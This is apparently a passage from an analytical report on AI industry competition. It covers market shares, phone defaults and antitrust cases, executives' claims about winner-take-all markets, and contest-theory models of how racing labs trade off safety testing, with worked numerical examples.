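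Something similar to the invented example has happened on Vercel, a service that hosts websites and applications. MindStudio's *Open Weights vs Closed Weights* reports that DeepSeek handled 25.2% of tokens there and Anthropic 24.5%, but Anthropic and OpenAI still received the overwhelming majority of spending. The exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, because MindStudio sells tools for building AI agents and Vercel's customers are mostly web developers.

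In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) combined downloads with other measures, such as how many new models people had built from each one, and found that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then extended their lead. The comparison excludes the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, which nobody can download. Lambert also campaigns for more American open models, and a growing Chinese lead supports his case.

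Competition authorities normally define a market, calculate shares and then judge whether the leader has market power. Thomas argues that where no one can calculate reliable shares, these steps merge into a single analysis of how competition works. An authority would then ask more directly what customers could and would do if their supplier raised its price or lowered its quality. He thinks this will take more research, especially surveys. Surveys could also cover the businesses and free users missing from card-payment data.

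### Defaults on phones and in other apps

A default can win customers who never compare suppliers. Apple built ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system, and in August 2025 Elon Musk's X Corp and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI, alleging that the integration was exclusive and illegally shut out rival chatbots (Claims Journal, *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple*, 2026). Apple and OpenAI replied that the integration had never been exclusive (Constantin, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims*, 2026).

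Musk's companies dropped their claims against Apple on 14 September 2026 without disclosing any terms in the filing. Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reports that the court later refused to let OpenAI see the confidential settlement because it was not relevant to the remaining claims, which are against OpenAI. A jury in Fort Worth, Texas, is due to hear those claims in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Reuters.

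The dispute over exclusivity matters because Mehta's remedy in the search case lets Google pay for defaults but not for exclusivity. If Apple was free to add other chatbots, its arrangement with OpenAI looks more like the deals he allowed. iPhone owners could also download Grok, xAI's chatbot, although many people use only what is already on their phone.

A default is also worth less to a chatbot than to a search engine in one respect. Google used the queries from Safari to improve its search results, whereas user data now seems to add little to the quality of a foundation model. However, the default assistant on a phone gets the first chance to learn about the phone's owner and to get permission to read messages and use other apps. This advantage could grow as people rely more on agents.

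The companies that control phones and browsers may gain most from this. The search judgment stops Google from paying others to exclude rival assistants, but Google kept Chrome and Android and can promote Gemini in both. In Europe, the Digital Markets Act sets rules for the largest digital platforms, and virtual assistants are among the services it can cover. Constantin notes that the European Commission has never applied the Act to one. In March 2026, commercial broadcasters asked the Commission to bring assistants such as Siri under the Act. In a review that April, the Commission called the Act well suited to AI and declined to add a separate category for AI.

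In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses to shut out other companies' general-purpose chatbots from January 2026, while keeping its own Meta AI in the app. The European Commission opened an investigation under ordinary antitrust law in December 2025. Chatbots have weak network effects, but WhatsApp has strong ones because people need to use the same app as their friends. By excluding other chatbots, Meta could use those network effects to win users for its assistant even if a rival had a better model.

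## What the heads of AI companies say about winner-take-all markets

The people who run AI companies have to decide how much to spend, and how soon to release a model, before anyone knows whether the market will tip. They act on what they expect, even if they turn out to be wrong. Since 2015 they have made three different claims about how the contest will end:

- One seller will end up with most of the sales.
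- Whoever first builds AI of a certain ability will gain a decisive advantage, in business or in politics.
- A few companies will share the market.

The ability in question is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Some of these claims are compatible. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, roughly believes both that several companies will share the sales and that the first country to reach AGI will have great power over the others.

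### Fear of Google, 2015–2018

OpenAI grew out of a worry that Google would develop AI first. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). Musk gave the same reason in April 2026, when his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission came to trial. He testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time, and that "[t]here was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

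OpenAI (2024) published a further selection of emails in response to the lawsuit. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, advised Musk to "[l]ock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to a startup's chips. He wrote that, with enough money, OpenAI had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". He thought the hardware for AGI might cost less than $10 billion in total. His argument was about being first and had little to do with sales. Altman later recalled that the founders had not contemplated products at all.

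That September Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, told Musk that his terms for a new for-profit company could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They all already feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship", and they did not want to make one possible at OpenAI. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI.

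Musk wrote in January 2018 that without dramatic action "everyone except for Google will be consigned to irrelevance". In December he put OpenAI's chance of mattering at "0%. Not 1%" and said it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI later led the field, but Musk had made his forecast conditional on its execution and resources not changing dramatically, and both did change. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and $13 billion in all. Vanian (2019) reported in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* that Altman was saying by October 2019 that the first billion was far too little. Musk was wrong that only Google could keep up, and he seems to have dropped that idea by 2023, when he founded xAI years behind the leaders.

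In its 2018 charter, OpenAI also treated AGI development as a race with a finish. It warned that the late stages could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions." If a safety-conscious project with the right values came close to AGI first, OpenAI pledged to stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The pledge is easiest to apply when one project is clearly ahead. When the technical lead changes within weeks, as it did in the winter of 2025–26, several companies might meet the condition at once.

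### The advantage of starting early

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, feared depending on another company's technology. In April 2022 he wrote to his executives, "I don't want to be IBM and have OpenAI be Microsoft" (quoted by Digital Today from a CNBC report). IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computers, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable position. Nadella testified that the investment in OpenAI was a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own researchers (reported by GeekWire).

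A year later Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, stated the claim about sales more boldly. He wrote in an internal email that when the industry shifts to a new technology, the first company with a product "is the long-term winner just because they got started first". He added that the difference was sometimes a matter of weeks. VentureBeat's *As Anthropic seeks billions to take on OpenAI, industrial capture is nigh* quotes the email, which it took from the New York Times. Schillace's claim is wrong as a general rule, since VisiCalc and WordStar both started early and lost. But believing it gives an executive a reason to launch before testing is finished.

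Anthropic was raising money at the time, and according to VentureBeat it wanted as much as $5 billion over two years to take on OpenAI and enter more than a dozen industries. It told investors in its pitch that the leaders would be too far ahead "for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Readers have disagreed about whether "anyone" included OpenAI or only newcomers. If it meant only newcomers, Anthropic was predicting a closed group of suppliers rather than a single winner.

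Hassabis was more cautious. In January 2023 he told *Time* that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", and that DeepMind was right not to rush the release of a chatbot. He also complained of "freeloaders" who read other people's research without contributing any, and suggested that open publishing might have to end. Ending it would make a lead last longer, but he did not predict who would win the market.

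### Amodei's case for three or four suppliers

Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, "I don't think this field's going to be a monopoly." He expected "three, maybe four" companies, as in cloud computing. He said monopolies such as Facebook usually come from network effects, whereas high entry costs produce industries with a few firms. He argued that a newcomer to AI would have to risk perhaps $100 billion and find a great deal of expertise, and that its entry would then lower the profits that had attracted it. He also thought models differed from each other more than cloud services do.

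Amodei appealed to the Cournot equilibrium, a standard theory of markets with few sellers. In this theory, each company chooses how much to produce, given what the others produce, and the price settles at the level at which the total output sells. The theory suits AI fairly well because, as Amodei pointed out, companies must buy their computing power before they know what demand will be.

Suppose the most anyone will pay for a unit of AI is $14, each unit costs $2 to produce, and the price falls by $1 for every billion units sold. If n identical companies compete, each earns (12 / (n + 1))² billion dollars a year before paying for research and training.

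| Number of suppliers | Price | Profit of each, before research and training | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8.00 | $36 billion | $36 billion |
| 2 | $6.00 | $16 billion | $32 billion |
| 3 | $5.00 | $9 billion | $27 billion |
| 4 | $4.40 | $5.8 billion | $23 billion |

If research and training cost each company $8 billion a year, three companies can survive and a fourth would lose money, even without network effects or exclusive contracts. But each of the three earns only $1 billion, and would earn $28 billion if the other two disappeared, so a company in a stable group of three can still have strong reasons to try for the whole market.

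Patel objected that three leading companies already existed and none was making a profit. He said that if one of them stopped training new models, its margins would last about two months. Amodei answered that each model earns back its cost, and that companies lose money because the next model costs so much more. He expected the growth in costs to level off, since spending on computing power was tripling every year and the economy could not grow that fast. That seems right in the long run, but it leaves open how many companies will remain when the growth stops.

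He mentioned one counter-argument himself, which is that if AI models learn to build other AI models, anyone might be able to enter the market, and nothing would protect the existing suppliers. Korinek and Vipra expect the same development to favour the leader.

In the same interview, Amodei said he expected one or more "critical moments" at which AI gives the first country or coalition to get there a large advantage in national security, and he wanted democracies to be in the stronger position. This differs from what OpenAI's founders feared in 2017, because a winning coalition could contain several competing companies. Amodei also seems unhappy with his own forecast for the market. That month he expressed "deep discomfort" with how quickly and accidentally power had become concentrated in the industry (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*).

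### Altman's change of mind

Altman's view has changed most clearly. In 2019 OpenAI capped its investors' returns. In 2023 OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explained that the cap removed the incentive "to capture value without bound" and to risk releasing something catastrophic. Altman told Forbes that February that he could imagine AGI breaking capitalism (Fortune (2023)).

In May 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would remove its limit on investors' returns. In a letter to staff and others, published by OpenAI (2025), he wrote that the limit had "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but did not in "a world of many great AGI companies".

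In a hypothetical case, an investor puts $1 billion into OpenAI and can take out at most $20 billion. If OpenAI comes to dominate a vast market, the stake might be worth $100 billion, and the limit would deny the investor $80 billion. If many companies share the market and the stake is worth $10 billion, the limit has no effect, so removing it gains the investor nothing. Removing the limit is therefore valuable only to people who think a huge return is still possible. Altman also had a plainer motive, as Fortune (2025) reported, because a normal structure would make it easier to raise money and buy companies.

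Altman did not make clear in the letter what he expects for customers. That same year he told founders and investors that he wanted ChatGPT to become people's "core AI subscription", a service that remembers the context of a user's whole life (Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the 'Core AI Subscription'* (2025)). Many companies could reach AGI while most people still kept their data with one of them.

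By April 2026, Altman was describing a different choice, in which either "a small handful of companies" would control superintelligence or people would hold power in a decentralised way. He wrote in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) that OpenAI wanted to put AI in as many hands as possible. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that he did not offer a variety of competing providers as the alternative to concentrated control. If everybody used OpenAI's models, access would be wide but supply would be concentrated. The new principles leave out the 2018 pledge to stop competing, though Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve safety problems before going further.

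### What each speaker had to gain

Most of these statements helped the speaker get something.

| Statement | Audience | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2018: only Google will matter | OpenAI's other founders, privately | A merger with Tesla, or far more money for OpenAI |
| Nadella, 2022: Microsoft must not become IBM | His executives, privately | Protection against dependence on OpenAI |
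| Anthropic, 2023: nobody will catch the leaders | Investors | Up to $5 billion |
| Altman, 2025: there are many great AGI companies | Staff and other interested parties | Support for removing the profit limit |
| Amodei, 2026: three or four companies will share the market | The public | Perhaps to reassure investors and regulators |

Nadella's email is probably the best evidence of sincere belief. He wrote it to colleagues, it was embarrassing when it came out, and Microsoft spent billions in line with it. Musk's emails were also private, but he was bargaining for control, and a hopeless picture of OpenAI's prospects helped his case. OpenAI, which he was suing, also chose which of his messages to publish first.

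Amodei's forecast is convenient because investors want to hear that profits will not fall to zero, and regulators want to hear that there will be no monopoly. He joked to Patel that his lawyers never want him to use the word "monopoly." He may still have been sincere, and he gave economic reasons that anyone can check. However, Fortune was writing about a possible $2 trillion stock offering by October, so Anthropic had a strong financial interest in what investors thought of the industry.

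*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately project less revenue than they expect, so that they can beat their forecasts and because outsiders would not believe their actual expectations.

Altman also has to persuade several audiences at once. In September 2026 he told Axios that the next models would be "sobering for everybody", and four days later he said there had never been a better time to start a company. OpenAI needs people to believe both claims, as The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of 'sobering' AI* says.

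Chief executives' statements are also a poor guide to what their staff think. Nolan (2025) reported that the safety researcher Steven Adler called the race to AGI a "very risky gamble" when he announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI. Adler was only one person, and he was describing danger rather than how many companies would survive.

### Spending, prices and rivals' clouds

Heavy spending on compute doesn't show whether a company is trying to win the whole market, even though conduct ought to be harder to fake than words. In *Our principles*, Altman admits that "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" looks weird, and explains it by his belief in a future of universal prosperity. A company with that aim would also buy far ahead of its revenue, but so would one that simply expected demand to grow fast.

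Amodei's figures, which he described as stylised, show why an AI company's losses are hard to interpret. In one example, a model costs $1 billion to train one year, then brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run the next, for a total profit of $2 billion. But if the company spends $10 billion in that second year on training its successor, it reports a loss of $7 billion for the year. Overestimating demand can also cause a loss. In another example, a company pays $100 billion for computing power, uses half of it to earn $150 billion from customers, and makes a profit of $50 billion. If only half that demand appears, revenue falls to $75 billion and the company loses $25 billion, although it has more computing power left for research.

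A leader's willingness to risk bankruptcy is more telling evidence of how they expect the market to develop. Patel asked why Anthropic did not buy much more computing power, given how soon Amodei expected a "country of geniuses in a data center". Amodei replied that a company could go bankrupt if its forecast was off by only a year. He has mocked rivals for over-leveraging, and projections given to investors had Anthropic breaking even in 2028, two years before OpenAI (Fortune). This caution fits his forecast of a shared market, in which it is worth surviving in second or third place. But he also said that Anthropic was buying about as much as the biggest companies were, so he and Altman may differ less in the risks they accept than their statements suggest.

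Pricing also suggests that AI companies are competing in the market rather than for it. Netscape gave its browser away to gain users, whereas Amodei told Patel that margins on running the models were "very positive". The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) agrees that these margins are above zero, although he thinks the industry is far from working out its pricing. Goldstein and Salib's figures for ChatGPT are also consistent with positive margins. Free versions of chatbots, however, are closer to Netscape's tactic.

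In 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT-3. By May 2026, GeekWire reports, the two companies had made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and allowed any cloud provider to sell OpenAI's products. If Nadella still thought that control of OpenAI's technology would decide who became the next Microsoft, he would have been reluctant to give up exclusivity. The change is weaker evidence of what OpenAI expects, because selling through every cloud would help it whether it expected to share the market or hoped to dominate it.

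A large investment doesn't show that the investor expects a single winner. In January 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on its $13 billion investment in OpenAI. Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, told the court that the return could just as easily have been zero. If those were the only two outcomes, Microsoft would break even on average with a one-in-seven chance of success. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM'* calls the investment a survival bet, and people make such bets on outcomes they think unlikely.

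### How a wrong belief can come true

Even a modest suspicion that one company will take the whole market can change what a developer does. Suppose that heavy spending gives a developer a 40% chance of building the next great model first and a 60% chance of going bankrupt, while moderate spending gives it a 10% chance of being first and no risk of bankruptcy. Suppose also that the market is worth $36 billion a year to a single supplier, or $9 billion a year to each of three.

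| | If the first takes everything | If three suppliers share |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy spending is worth | $14.4 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Moderate spending is worth | $3.6 billion | $9 billion |

If p is the probability that the developer gives to a single winner, heavy spending is the better choice when:

14.4p + 3.6(1 − p) > 3.6p + 9(1 − p)

This works out to p > 1/3, so a chief executive who thinks a shared market is twice as likely as a single winner is exactly at the threshold for betting the company. The true structure of the market is not part of the calculation and affects only what happens after the decision.

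Other companies then have to respond. In the Cournot example, three suppliers could survive when research and training cost $8 billion a year. Suppose one becomes convinced that only the leader will survive and raises its spending to $12 billion. If the others must match it to keep their customers, each earns $9 billion, spends $12 billion and loses $3 billion, so one has to leave. If spending rose to $20 billion, even two suppliers would lose money, and only one could remain. The market would then have a single winner because a company expected one, even though customers, technology and running costs had not changed.

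Musk told Sutskever that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". This is sensible advice for one company, but if all companies follow it, each speeds up in response to rivals that are further behind than it thinks. Investors can add to this effect by funding only the company they expect to win, which gives companies one reason to tell them that nobody will be able to catch up.

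The belief in a single winner can also be self-defeating. The company that spends the most may go bankrupt, leaving the market to more careful rivals. Spending also can't drive out followers that copy the leader's model cheaply, without having to match its research budget. A false belief in a single winner is most likely to come true when customers insist on the very best model, because every supplier then has to keep up with the biggest spender.

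## How each kind of competition affects the size and timing of safety trade-offs

A company that expects only one supplier to survive can try to get ahead by spending more, or by giving up safety. A simple model from contest theory, which Corchón surveys in *The theory of contests*, helps show how much safety a company would give up and when.

### Two labs and one prize

Suppose two equally capable labs compete for a prize worth V. Each can give up some safety to gain speed, for example by skipping tests. Let x be what that safety is worth to the lab itself, because of the lawsuits, accidents and lost trust it would prevent. Lab i beats lab j with probability:

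x_i^r / (x_i^r + x_j^r)

Here r measures how decisive shortcuts are. If one lab gives up twice as much safety as the other, its odds of winning are 2 to 1 when r is 1, and 4 to 1 when r is 2. Each lab maximises its expected winnings minus what it gives up:

V x_i^r / (x_i^r + x_j^r) − x_i

A lab stops giving up safety when giving up one more unit would add just one unit to its expected winnings. When both labs do this, each gives up rV/4 units of safety.

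With V = 100 and r = 1, each lab gives up 25. A lab that gave up only 15 while its rival stayed at 25 would keep 10 more, but its chance of winning would fall from 50% to 37.5%, lowering its expected winnings by 12.5. If it gave up 35 instead, it would lose another 10 but raise its expected winnings by only 8.3. Each lab ends up with a 50% chance of winning, the same as if both had given up only 1.

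If r is 0.5, each lab gives up 12.5, and if r is 2, each gives up 50, which is everything it can expect to win. Above 2, both labs would lose on average, so the formula no longer applies.

Shortcuts improve a competitor's odds less when technological uncertainty is higher. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models a contest between two countries. By its formula, racing while an equally matched rival pauses raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 82% if the uncertainty is 0.1, but only to 57% if it is 0.5.

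### The same prize in ten yearly parts

In a contest for the market, each lab gives up all 25 before the market tips. If the prize of 100 is instead split into ten separate yearly pools of 10, each lab gives up 2.5 a year, still 25 in total. Spreading the prize therefore changes when labs give up safety but not the total they give up, which varies with r.

Timing matters if large shortcuts do disproportionate harm. A lab skips its least useful tests first, and skips important ones only when it is in a great hurry. If the harm in each year equals the square of that year's shortcut, the single contest causes 625 units of harm per lab, while the ten smaller ones cause 62.5 in total.

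This tenfold difference depends on the assumptions that the labs repair each year's shortcuts before the next year, that every year is equally dangerous, and that r is the same in both cases. Changing these assumptions can reverse the result.

| Assumption | Harm per lab, single contest | Harm per lab, ten yearly pools |
|---|---|---|
| Harm grows with the square of the shortcut | 625 | 62.5 |
| Harm is proportional to the shortcut | 25 | 25 |
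| Harm grows with the square root, so small shortcuts do most of the damage | 5 | 15.8 |
| Squared harm, and shortcuts pile up unrepaired in the yearly contests, while the winner of the single contest repairs its own after a year | 625 | 2,406 |
| Squared harm, and models become twice as dangerous every year, with the single contest in year one | 625 | 6,394 |
| Squared harm, with r = 0.5 in the single contest and r = 2 in the yearly ones | 156 | 250 |

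The fourth and fifth cases are the most worrying for coexisting AI developers, because the developers may never get a year with little competitive pressure in which to catch up on safety, and their models keep getting more capable. However, the single contest also involves dangerous models if it comes late.

The yearly pools must also be independent. Suppose switching costs give the winner of the first pool a 70% chance of winning each of the other nine. The first-year winner can expect 63 from the later pools and the loser 27. Winning the first pool is therefore worth 46, which is the pool's own 10 plus the difference of 36, so each lab gives up 11.5 in the first year instead of 2.5. High switching costs can make much of the pressure come earlier even if both labs survive.

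The total prize is usually larger in a contest for the market. In the earlier Cournot example, one supplier earned $36 billion a year, while three together earned $27 billion. Coexisting sellers may also have loyal customers whom nobody is competing for, which shrinks the contested pool further. Both differences make the sacrifice of safety larger in a contest for the market.

### The pre-tipping window

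The labs above start level. To see how a lab's position affects its incentives, suppose that its chance of becoming dominant depends on its present share of users, s, in percent:

1 / (1 + e^(−(s − 50)/5))

With a prize of 100, the value of one more percentage point of share is highest near the balance point.

| Share of users | Chance of becoming dominant | Value of one more point of share |
|---|---|---|
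| 30% | 2% | 0.4 |
| 40% | 12% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 50% | 5.0 |
| 60% | 88% | 1.9 |
| 70% | 98% | 0.3 |

When a lab has 50% of the market, a few customers may decide which product gets the self-reinforcing advantage. A lab with 70% will almost certainly win, and one with 30% will almost certainly lose, whichever product those customers choose. Suppose a round of testing is worth 2 to the lab but delays its release long enough to lose it one point of share. The lab will do the testing if its share is 30%, 60% or 70%, where a point of share is worth less than 2, and skip it at 40% or 50%, where a point is worth more.

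An accident that drives away customers also harms a lab most when the market could tip either way, so labs have a reason to be cautious during that period as well as to hurry. But a lab sees the harm from a delay immediately, while a flaw may not be discovered until the market has tipped.

Uncertainty about when the market will tip can spread out the pressure. Suppose the market has a 10% chance of tipping each year, and only the labs' efforts in the year it tips affect who wins. Each year's contest is then worth 10 on average, so each lab gives up 2.5 a year until the market tips, which takes ten years on average. The pattern is the same as with the yearly pools, although only one lab wins.

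If the market must tip by a deadline, labs give up more safety each year that it hasn't tipped. For example, if it is certain to tip within ten years and equally likely to do so in any of them, each lab gives up 2.5 in the first year. If it still hasn't tipped, that rises to 5 in the sixth year and 25 in the tenth.

Uncertainty is more dangerous when labs mistake every release for the decisive one. Each lab would then give up 25 units of safety every year. Over ten years, it would give up 250 units and cause 6,250 units of harm.

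### Close races and secure leaders

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyzes how a leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with 0. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams.

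Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If it just manages this, it gets about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). Overtaking stops being worthwhile when these are equal, so the leader can afford a safety level of:

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's AI is 30% likely to be safe. Halving the enmity raises this to 60%, and doubling the lead as well raises it to 100%.

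Enmity can be read commercially as how much a lab would lose by coming second. A lab that would go out of business has an e close to 1, while one that would keep a decent share of the market has a lower e. On this reading, competition for the market is more dangerous than competition in the market because the losing lab loses more, and it is most dangerous when the leading labs are nearly level.

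The number of teams and what they know also matter. The table gives the chance of disaster when giving up all safety helps a team as much as moving from the lowest possible capability to the highest (μ = 1 in the model).

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
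| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge is harmful here because a weak team learns that it needs safety shortcuts, or a leader learns that someone is close behind. Public leaderboards give AI companies much of this information. Adding teams increases the risk in every pair of columns, but Armstrong and colleagues found that it lowers the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than shortcuts, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win.

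These teams choose their safety levels only once, whereas in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, two firms adjust their pace as the race goes on. Each can take one step per period, or two at more than twice the cost. If they are level and near the end, both go fast. If one is two steps behind, it drops out, and the leader slows to the cheaper pace.

When the gap is one step, each firm tries to be unpredictable. If the leader always went slowly, its rival would catch up, and if it always went fast, its rival would drop out and the leader would no longer need to hurry. If the leader is one step from the finish and the fast pace costs 20 a period, it goes slowly 40% of the time when the prize is 100 and 20% of the time when the prize is 200.

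The paper is about research spending and does not mention safety. But if going fast means skipping tests, the danger is greatest while the firms are nearly level, and a firm with a secure lead can slow down. The paper also found that followers give up sooner when leaders can watch them closely. If each firm learns of its rival's progress only after a delay, a follower can catch up before the leader reacts.

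### Trailing firms and new contests

A trailing firm may gamble instead of giving up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about rival states, compares the laggard to a runner who can win only by cutting corners. If the laggard is far behind, or not very hostile to the leader, it waits, and catching up raises the danger. If it is capable and very hostile, it deploys technology it doesn't understand well, and catching up lowers the danger because it no longer needs to gamble. A close race can therefore be safer than an uneven one, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues' formula suggests.

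Companies have a further reason to gamble when they have little to lose. Suppose a careful release gives a trailing lab a 5% chance of winning 100. A rushed release gives it a 12% chance, but also a 10% chance of an accident that does 100 in damage. A company rich enough to pay for all the damage expects to gain 5 from the careful release and only 2 from the rushed one. A company with just 20 in assets would lose at most 20 in an accident, so it expects to gain 10 from rushing.

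This worry has some experimental support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Falling behind led participants to make unsafe choices. But the planned comparison between levels of risk did not give the expected result, and participants' attitudes to risk did not explain their behaviour. The participants were also not running companies, so the experiment is better evidence of how people react to losing than of how much testing a lab would skip.

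A new contest renews the pressure and can put the leader behind. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* also describes a two-stage race in which a trailing firm may get lucky and finish the first stage before the leader. The trailing firm then becomes the favourite, and the old leader may drop out. A new training method could have a similar effect in AI, and the former leader may then be the one tempted to gamble.

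### How much a decisive contest adds

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies a contest model to the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs choose how much of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. Each gains from arriving early, but a catastrophe caused by any of them destroys the value of all three. In the baseline, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning against a rival by 2.5.

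| How decisive early arrival is | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Half the baseline | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Baseline | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Twice the baseline | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

If all three labs followed one rule that maximised their joint value, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. The gap arises because each lab wants to win the contest and ignores the part of the danger that falls on its rivals. If each lab counted all the danger it adds but the contest remained, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33%. The two causes reinforce each other, so blaming the contest for the whole difference between 75% and 12% would be misleading.

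The direction of the result is more believable than its size. The 75% is an assumption taken from an AI Futures Project scenario, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that labs would put half their computing power into research. When he started from 25% instead, the contest explained 44% of the gap between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders of removing the causes, compared with 65% in the baseline.

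Extra safety work also has less effect when labs can respond by going faster. Gan calculates that if every lab raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, labs would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%, compared with 6% under a common rule. Stafford and colleagues found that this response can even make a safety improvement backfire, unless the technology is already safe enough.

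The number of labs affects the total in a similar way. In the simple contest with n equal labs and r = 1, each lab gives up (n − 1)V/n². For a prize of 100, each gives up 25 with two labs, 22 with three and 19 with four, but their combined sacrifice rises from 50 to 67 and then 75. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also found that adding firms to the race shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda's explanation is that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part (UChicago Harris, 2026). Suppose a catastrophe is worth −100 to a firm and winning the race is worth 50. The chance of catastrophe is 30% if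 the firm stays out and 31% if it races, and racing gives it a 20% chance of winning. Staying out is then worth −30 and racing is worth −31 + 10 = −21, so the firm races.

### Pressure among sellers who coexist

Gan's case without a contest is not quite competition in the market, because his labs earn no extra profit from serving customers along the way. Real sellers do earn that profit, so they can gain from rushing out better models even if no seller will ever dominate the market.

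Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that earn profits continuously. A company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction, g, of the fastest speed at which the companies can develop. Whenever the better model is ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. If that risk does not depend on how far ahead the model is, two thresholds matter:

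(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a company's own profit by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%, while safety advances half as fast. The thresholds are 5% and 10% a year. Below 5%, the companies can't sustain restraint and both race. Between 5% and 10%, they may either race or advance only as fast as safety does, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 10%, they can sustain restraint but not constant racing.

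Coexisting companies therefore race hardest when they think the danger is small. They may race for longer than firms in a contest that ends, because neither ever wins. But they have future profits to protect, and each can respond to what the other does. If a rival's progress lowered a company's profits by 15% instead of 10%, restraint would become possible at 2.5%, because the companies would gain less if both raced.

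Secrecy weakens this restraint, which in the middle range lasts only if new models become public soon enough for a rival to respond. Armstrong and colleagues found, by contrast, that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous. Their teams act only once and can't respond to one another later, so they can use that information only to judge how many shortcuts they need to take. Transparency is therefore more likely to help when companies expect to keep competing than when they are in a final race.

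A lasting first-mover advantage can undo the benefit of coexistence. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can release a product now or test it first. Suppose each product independently has a 10% chance of being unsafe. A safe product earns 100 per period for a sole seller, an accident costs that seller 1,000, and testing reveals any danger. A sole seller that releases without testing then loses 10 on average in the first period.

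If a firm that releases first will keep 70% of the market when its rival arrives, instead of 50%, it gains 20 later whenever both products are safe, which happens 81% of the time. The expected gain of about 16 exceeds the loss of 10, so the firm releases early. Its rival has the same incentive, so both release untested products, split the market evenly, and each lose 5. If the first firm would keep only 55%, the expected gain is about 4 and both wait. A large enough lasting advantage can therefore lead both firms to skip testing, even though neither becomes a monopolist.

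Competition can also delay releases. When products have similar flaws and testing is unreliable, a firm may wait for its rival to release first and learn from what goes wrong. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, because the firms together would learn more and make more money by releasing sooner.

### When buyers pay for safety

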